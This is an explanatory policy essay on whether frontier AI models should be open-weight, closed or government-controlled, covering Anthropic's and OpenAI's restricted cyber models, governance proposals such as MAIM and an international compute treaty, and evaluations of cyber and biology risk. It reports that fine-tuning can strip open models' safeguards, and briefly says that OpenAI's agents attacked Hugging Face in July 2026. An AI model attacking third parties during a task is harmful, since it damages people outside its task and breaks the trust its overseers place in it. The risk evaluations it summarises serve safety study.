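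Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, by Anthropic's own count. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of its partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figures count flaws found, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them. Still, finding so many flaws is fair evidence that a closed release can give defenders real help.

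According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company has since extended the approach to biology, with a separate verification programme for life scientists who want to use Mythos 5.2.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already been vetting security researchers for access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, it tied access to a threshold in its own safety rules. Under those rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

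On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI said it planned to sell the model widely but limit advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as "a handful of partners". It said it would then extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

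OpenAI thus set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and picked the testers. Fortune reports that the company also sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

### Amodei's position

The industry letter of July 2026 put Anthropic under pressure because Google and OpenAI, its main closed-model rivals, had signed it. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

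His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models won't reliably do what people want. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

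He asks for three other measures. The first is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling. The second is to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the best American models. The third is to require safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, and he thinks testing would have to be global to work.

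Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

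### The charge of self-interest

Critics had already claimed that Anthropic had business reasons for refusing to sign. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source".

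Amodei answered that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. This addresses the charge that he wants a ban, but not the fact that his own measures would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow the Chinese developers who undercut its prices, and the White House has accused one of them, Moonshot, of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. A measure that helps Anthropic can also be good for everyone else.

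Amodei proposes testing models but doesn't specify what should happen to those that fail. A closed model could pass partly because its developer watches users and blocks dangerous requests, while an open model with the same abilities could fail because its users can remove the safeguards. A rule against releasing models that fail would then amount to a ban on the strongest open models, though Amodei never asks for one. He anticipates this objection, saying that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he points to early research on training them more safely.

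The Next Web also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted its models in June, Anthropic objected that rival models such as GPT-5.5 already offered the same capability. Supporters of open weights similarly argue that restrictions only take tools from people who obey them. The best defence comes from The Next Web itself: selling access to a model you control is different from publishing it forever. Anthropic can therefore consistently oppose both the June order and the release of dangerous weights. But its June argument weakens the case for restricting any capability that several competitors already sell.

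### Who should choose the users

Even if Amodei's motives are entirely good, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should decide who gets Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security companies have particular reason to worry, because Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service or product.

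The company does have advantages as a gatekeeper, because it knows the model best and can see misuse and cut off the user. A government has less commercial interest in the choice, but in June the American government favoured its own country's institutions. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Under the October programme, Anthropic still decides whom to admit, with the US government involved in the top tier. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

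## The case for government control and the proposals to divide it

Some writers trust neither the public nor private companies with the most powerful AI. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built yet. Many want governments to control it or forbid it for now. Others fear a government monopoly about as much as a corporate one, and look for ways to divide control without publishing everything.

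### An American national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of American government project would be developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies could work for the government without being owned by it, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and sell civilian versions of their systems once the most dangerous period was over.

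He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also argues for it. In his view, a chief executive with superintelligence would have something like a private nuclear arsenal, whereas a government answers to Congress, the courts and soldiers who are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and those checks have lasted for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

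Aschenbrenner's other main reason is theft. He thinks no private company could keep Chinese spies away from the weights, and that a company's precautions are worthless if a less careful government steals the system. He rejects publishing everything for the same reason, but would allow open models that trail the best by a couple of years, far longer than the present lag of several months.

One objection is that governments are slow and often incompetent. Aschenbrenner himself gives an example. After Einstein warned the American president in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and had to wait months for it. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would cope, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to "praying for the best".

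He says less about who would oversee the project. Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of the new project. That would help a little, but the checks he trusts work best when people know what their government is doing, and he wants this project to be extremely secret.

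### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats advanced AI as a matter of national security but rejects a new Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that satellites would easily spot the project's site, and that China would attack it rather than wait for the United States to dominate the world or lose control of the system.

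Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that anyone can achieve the security that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Removing these researchers would send their talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and accept that a superpower may still steal them.

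They call their alternative a "Multipolar Strategy". Companies would keep building AI under fairly light rules, such as mandatory testing and liability for misuse, and several "responsible states" would have advanced models. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and would agree to ban the release of weights for models with dangerous abilities, such as those of an expert virologist. They criticize companies more narrowly than Aschenbrenner does, arguing that voluntary restraint by industry cannot stop governments from racing for military dominance.

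Rival states would watch each other, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to stop any of them from seizing a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would first spy on it. If that wasn't enough, it could secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

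Critics doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the use of a nuclear weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

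Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a suitable red line is the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, with each generation designing the next. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They say the danger of escalation comes from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

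The point about vagueness is a good one, but a foreign government would struggle to tell whether AI does most of a laboratory's research or all of it, whereas nobody can miss a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on inspections to show which is the case, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them.

### A joint international laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes replacing the rivals with a single laboratory that has a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek's V4-Pro took, and require cloud-computing companies to enforce the ban. The laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, would have no connection to the internet. It would start with models at roughly the level of GPT-4, try to prove them safe,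 and only then build stronger ones. All members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries.

Hausenloy and colleagues think private control is worse because a few American companies are racing in secret. Poorer countries can't restrain those companies, but may suffer some of the worst damage if something goes wrong.

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes several versions. One would train frontier models, while others would study only AI safety or apply AI to public goods such as clean energy. The comparison is a little misleading for MAGIC, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, while MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries.

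*Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but the design fits poorly with that aim. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could take part in the ban while few take part in the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust those few. They also imagine China, which is not a democracy, as a possible founder.

They themselves raise another objection, that many competing groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They answer that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would make its secrets harder to guard. They leave open whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

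### A treaty to halt the most advanced work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which nobody would hold superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that such a system could wipe out humanity. Their objection to private control, that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, applies equally to an international body such as MAGIC.

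The treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in MAGIC. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make up for a lack of chips. People could keep using existing models.

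The United States and China would form an executive council and could add other countries to it. Each of the two could check the other's compliance for itself. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) had already drafted a treaty that would set a ceiling on computing and provide for negotiations to set up an agency to enforce the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set out in detail how governments could find and monitor the chips.

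Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so each would continue too. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from very few suppliers, so inspectors can find and watch them. This answer is reasonable for now, but it will weaken as developers learn to do more with the same computing power, and Scher and colleagues accept that the thresholds may have to change.

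They also concede that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian rule. But they think racing is riskier, and they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A reader who puts that chance at one in a thousand could accept nearly all their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

The treaty and the sabotage strategy have more in common than their supporters' arguments suggest, because as a last resort both rely on one state attacking another to stop cheating. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, called for a moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Scher and colleagues would likewise allow treaty members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail.

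### Several projects instead of one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project of the kind Aschenbrenner proposes with keeping several separate ones. Merging them would reduce the race between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate projects anyway. It would also end the companies' competition to look the most responsible. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a bigger lead over China and more time for safety, or it might provoke China into merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the government, but spies would try harder to get in.

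The effect on power is clearer. If there were only one project, no rival would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power and making a coup easier. Forethought therefore leans against a merger, though it stresses that the question is very uncertain.

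It also suggests ways to keep a leader from pulling too far ahead. The government could make the leading project sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Or a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give the weights to several competing private companies, but not to the public, so that the companies could adapt and sell the models.

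Aschenbrenner would counter that a merger is inevitable and that only the state can keep out Chinese spies. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two developers. Forethought also sees no reason why the government couldn't help secure several projects, though it admits it isn't an expert in security.

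Forethought and MIRI disagree most about which disaster is more likely. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and says a high enough risk could outweigh its worry about concentrated power. It has since also examined joint development by governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but does not plan to continue most of that work.

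### Defensive technology and public models

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cares more about which technologies people build than about who owns the best AI. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that work without a central authority. He called this approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples included secure software, clean indoor air to slow epidemics, and tools that let the public check false claims online.

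Buterin thinks any monopoly on advanced AI is dangerous, including one held by an international body. In polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by a company, a government or an international group. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that some technology enthusiasts would rather wait than trust a single owner.

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin addressed the objection that advanced AI could arrive before the defences are ready. He would first make the users, sellers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. If that failed, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could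 shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running. This is a clever safeguard against favouritism, but it gives three bodies the power to stop all large AI machines under a plan meant to decentralise technology.

Switzerland has tried a modest form of public ownership. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which shares the top score for openness in Artificial Analysis' index. Public institutions decide how to train it, and anyone can use and inspect it. Its versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, are too small to compete with the best closed models, and universities can't easily afford to build one that could. Its developers describe it as a blueprint for trustworthy AI that others can build on. That is a good reason to fund it, but it does little to stop anyone from monopolising stronger systems.

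The larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual estimate based on its size and its 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. The ceilings in MAGIC and the MIRI treaty would both forbid another run of that size, even for a public university model well behind the frontier.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Berkeley researchers Asawa and Gonzalez call for public-interest institutions that can work at the frontier of AI. They object that companies decide which outsiders may examine their models, what those outsiders may study, and when their access ends. The new institutions would do their own research, train experts to advise governments, and share knowledge without always publishing model weights. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the AI companies started with much the same aims, until the cost drove them to seek profits. They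 therefore propose permanent funding from governments, philanthropists and industry. They don't estimate the cost, and industry money could bring back the conflict of interest they want to avoid.

### Antitrust relief in return for open weights

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. The leading American AI companies have asked Congress for an exemption so they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed requiring companies that claim the exemption to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

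The companies would keep their best models, and the public would get weaker ones that it could run without permission. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, mainly worries that developers will build on Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. The institute objects to leaving American releases to the companies' discretion because nobody can plan around one-off releases.

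The think tank acknowledges that the main difficulty is releasing models that are good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that such models are possible, but that the range is narrow. The range may be very narrow for cyber skills, because the best open Chinese models are only a few months behind the best closed models. An American release that lags further will have difficulty attracting users who need those skills, while a more recent one is more likely to fail the safety evaluation.

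The exemption could also weaken competition, because it would let the few strongest companies work together more closely. A company that values secrecy more than the exemption could decline the deal.

### A test case: a model that is good at cyberattack

The proposals differ widely on how they would treat a developer's model that can break into well-defended computer systems, as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra reportedly can.

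| Proposal | Who can use it? | Who can stop a misuse? | What if the holder is the wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | The government and its contractors | The chain of command | Congress, courts or disobedient officers must act |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Several states and vetted customers | The developer, for its own customers | Rival states can sabotage its AI projects |
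| MAGIC | The laboratory's staff | The laboratory | Member states must notice and intervene |
| Treaty to halt | Existing users, but nobody may train a much stronger one | Existing developers; inspectors can stop new training | The United States and China check each other |
| Several Western projects | Each project's customers | Each project and its regulator | A rival project can expose it and help the victim |
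| Buterin's d/acc | Depends on the owner | Defenders who have already secured their systems | The same defences work |
| Public open model | Anyone | Nobody, after release | Victims have the same model |
| Antitrust trade | The company's customers, and everyone if a version passes evaluation | The company, but only before release | Victims have an older or weaker model |

A government has its own interests in how such a model is used. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to expand their means of hacking rival AI projects, and note that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A spy agency that finds such a flaw has a reason to keep it secret, which leaves the product's other users exposed. Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners had the opposite incentive because they were looking for flaws in their own software.

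Harm can come from the holder's own system, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Closed models refused to help, so having several competing closed suppliers was not enough, and Hugging Face had to turn to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the best open model might have been two years old. The antitrust trade could have supplied a newer American one, unless the evaluators had rejected it for the same skills that made GLM-5.2 useful.

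GLM-5.2 is also available to criminals. The central projects and the treaty could prevent that kind of spread if they worked. But if a secret government project had attacked Hugging Face, the company would have needed help from that same government or one of its rivals.

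## Does release help attackers more than defenders?

The danger of publishing a model depends partly on what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what they could already cause. Suppose 1,000 people try to break into company networks, 20 of them succeed with existing tools, and 30 would succeed with a new open model. The release adds 10 break-ins. But if defenders use the same model to repair their systems, the total might fall below 20, and the release would have made companies safer.

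To apply this test, someone has to find out what attackers could do before, what the release adds, and how fast defenders can respond.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the answer depends partly on whether attackers could get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication changes little if they would work it out themselves or learn it from each other. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a result but not to have discovered it. Published weights mostly help people who can run a model but couldn't have paid to train it. A rich state with its own AI laboratory gains little from them, while a criminal gang that can rent a server may gain a lot.

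For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many users' computers then install the repair automatically. Defenses against a virus can take much longer to develop. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and instructions for making a dangerous virus could help an attacker long before anyone had a vaccine or treatment. Amodei's fear about biology rests on the same difference.

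Other fields fall in between. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. Some weaknesses are social and can't be patched. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

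Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure these effects, and they deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth. They mainly objected to borrowing arguments from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown graduates who copied GPT-2, had criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. A month may be enough time to repair a program, but teaching the public to distrust well-written text would take longer.

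Models can now find and exploit software flaws, so the computer-security argument applies to them, but only in part. Publishing a flaw lets the maker repair it, whereas publishing a model that finds flaws gives attackers a continuing supply of them. Defenders benefit if they search their own software first and install repairs before attackers can exploit the flaws.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

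Developers of open models have often reported how frequently the released version refuses dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to the risk because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this exercise, which assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

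The researchers compared the altered model with three open-weight rivals and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one test, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk and released the model.

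Wallace and colleagues did not also try to make the rival models more dangerous, so they probably underestimated the rivals and overstated what gpt-oss added. This strengthens the conclusion. But they admit that a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. They used fairly little training material, and it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous work.

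In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI tested against a changing baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

Comparing each new model only with those already available creates a serious problem, because the baseline keeps rising. If ten developers each publish a model four points better than the last, they add forty points in total, though no single release adds much. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk, meaning how dangerous it is regardless of what else is available. Shevlane and Dafoe went further in 2020, arguing that researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing and ask what decision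 they would want the whole field to make.

That is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule. But a single developer whose rivals will publish anyway prevents little by holding back, and gives up the benefits of openness. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to predict the effect of one release, but a government that used it as its only test could approve a series of releases, each adding little risk, that led to a model it would have rejected at the start.

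### Hacking

OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. In the company's simulated networks, every model it tested, including o3, scored zero without hints. The altered gpt-oss managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early. Its main weakness was therefore in carrying out long tasks of any kind, which models have since become much better at.

The lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 comes from tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. A longer exercise, called The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would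 take a human expert about 20 hours.

Open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro. Each V4-Pro attempt would be weaker, though. The model got less far than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best at hacking even when it came out.

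AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Four months is plenty for a software company that can repair a known flaw in a few weeks, but probably too short for a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update. The Glasswing partners found flaws faster than people could check and fix them, which suggests that repairing flaws will often be slower than finding them.

The comparison covers only hacking. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

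Later that month AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested a stronger open model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a target through a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
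| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two best |

GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average, so Kimi K3 was a clear advance for open models. On the browser test, which gives partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one run, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has directed it to and given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. The institutes also ran only a few tests, and they switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those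 models would get less help than the institutes measured.

Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. If they were stored as compactly as those of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which is too much for a home computer but not for a rented group of servers.

The July results do not cover open models released since then or show how the tested models would perform against a company whose security staff were actively defending it.

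### Biology

AI does very well on written biology tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now beat experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and at working out why an experiment failed. These results do not show that a beginner with a model can carry out an experiment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous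 biology questions. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

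Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

People had trouble getting correct answers from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because skills such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching someone.

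The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage, but it doesn't prove that AI gives no help. Fewer participants completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected (18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group), so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues say the trial should not be used to estimate the worst case, and its results may not carry over to the much stronger models of 2026.

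The trial also left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But complete beginners may be the wrong people to study. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the greatest danger comes from people who already have some skill. A trained biologist who lacks one specialised technique might gain more than the undergraduates did, because they could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

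All the models in the trial were closed, but with their filters off they resembled open models. One of them, o3, did about as well as the altered gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests, so the trial is fairly good evidence about gpt-oss. It is much weaker evidence about the models developers publish now.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. In the strictest version, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious biology words, or about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the rejected documents and put the harmless ones back.

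The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but just as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred.

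This is the most promising technical result for people who want both openness and safety, but it comes from small models that were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with stand-in questions, mostly multiple-choice. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, since the harmless stand-in collection they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

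OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining data was probably enough for it to learn most of the biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Some dangerous biology fits that description, but hacking fits it less well because so much of it is ordinary programming skill, and few people would want a model without that skill.

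### What open weights have given defenders

The best-documented defensive use of an open model is still Hugging Face's work with GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack. The marginal test applies to benefits too, and Hugging Face might have managed without GLM-5.2 if it had already been approved to use a less restricted closed model. But an open model needs no application, and applying for access to a closed one during a break-in would be too slow, since even Anthropic's current target for a decision is two days.

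Open release has also helped safety researchers. AISI's Model Transparency team does some research that requires a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to draw up their list of suspicious terms, and the open model ModernBERT to check the documents. They published their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others can study how removing the text changes a model internally.

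Open weights make independent testing easier too. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on other companies' computers rather than the developers'. AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off.

These examples show real benefits, but nobody knows how the total benefit compares with the total harm. CSET points out that access lets more people find and fix flaws but also lets more people exploit them, and that much of the effect is hard to quantify. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety.

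### What to measure before a release

Few developers do much of the testing that could settle whether release helps attackers more than defenders. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, looking for four testing practices that they recommend. They found all four for one family and none for most.

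For a single release, these measurements would be the most useful:

- **The model at its most dangerous.** Testers should do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but someone other than the developer should choose the tests and check the results.
- **The alternatives at their most dangerous.** The same testers should put equal effort into the best open models already available. They should also estimate what an attacker can get from closed models despite their safeguards.
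- **The help it gives to people.** A trial should compare people who have the new model with people who have only the existing tools, and it should include some with relevant training. It also has to be large enough. With a success rate as low as in the 2025 biology trial, the usual formula suggests a little over 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
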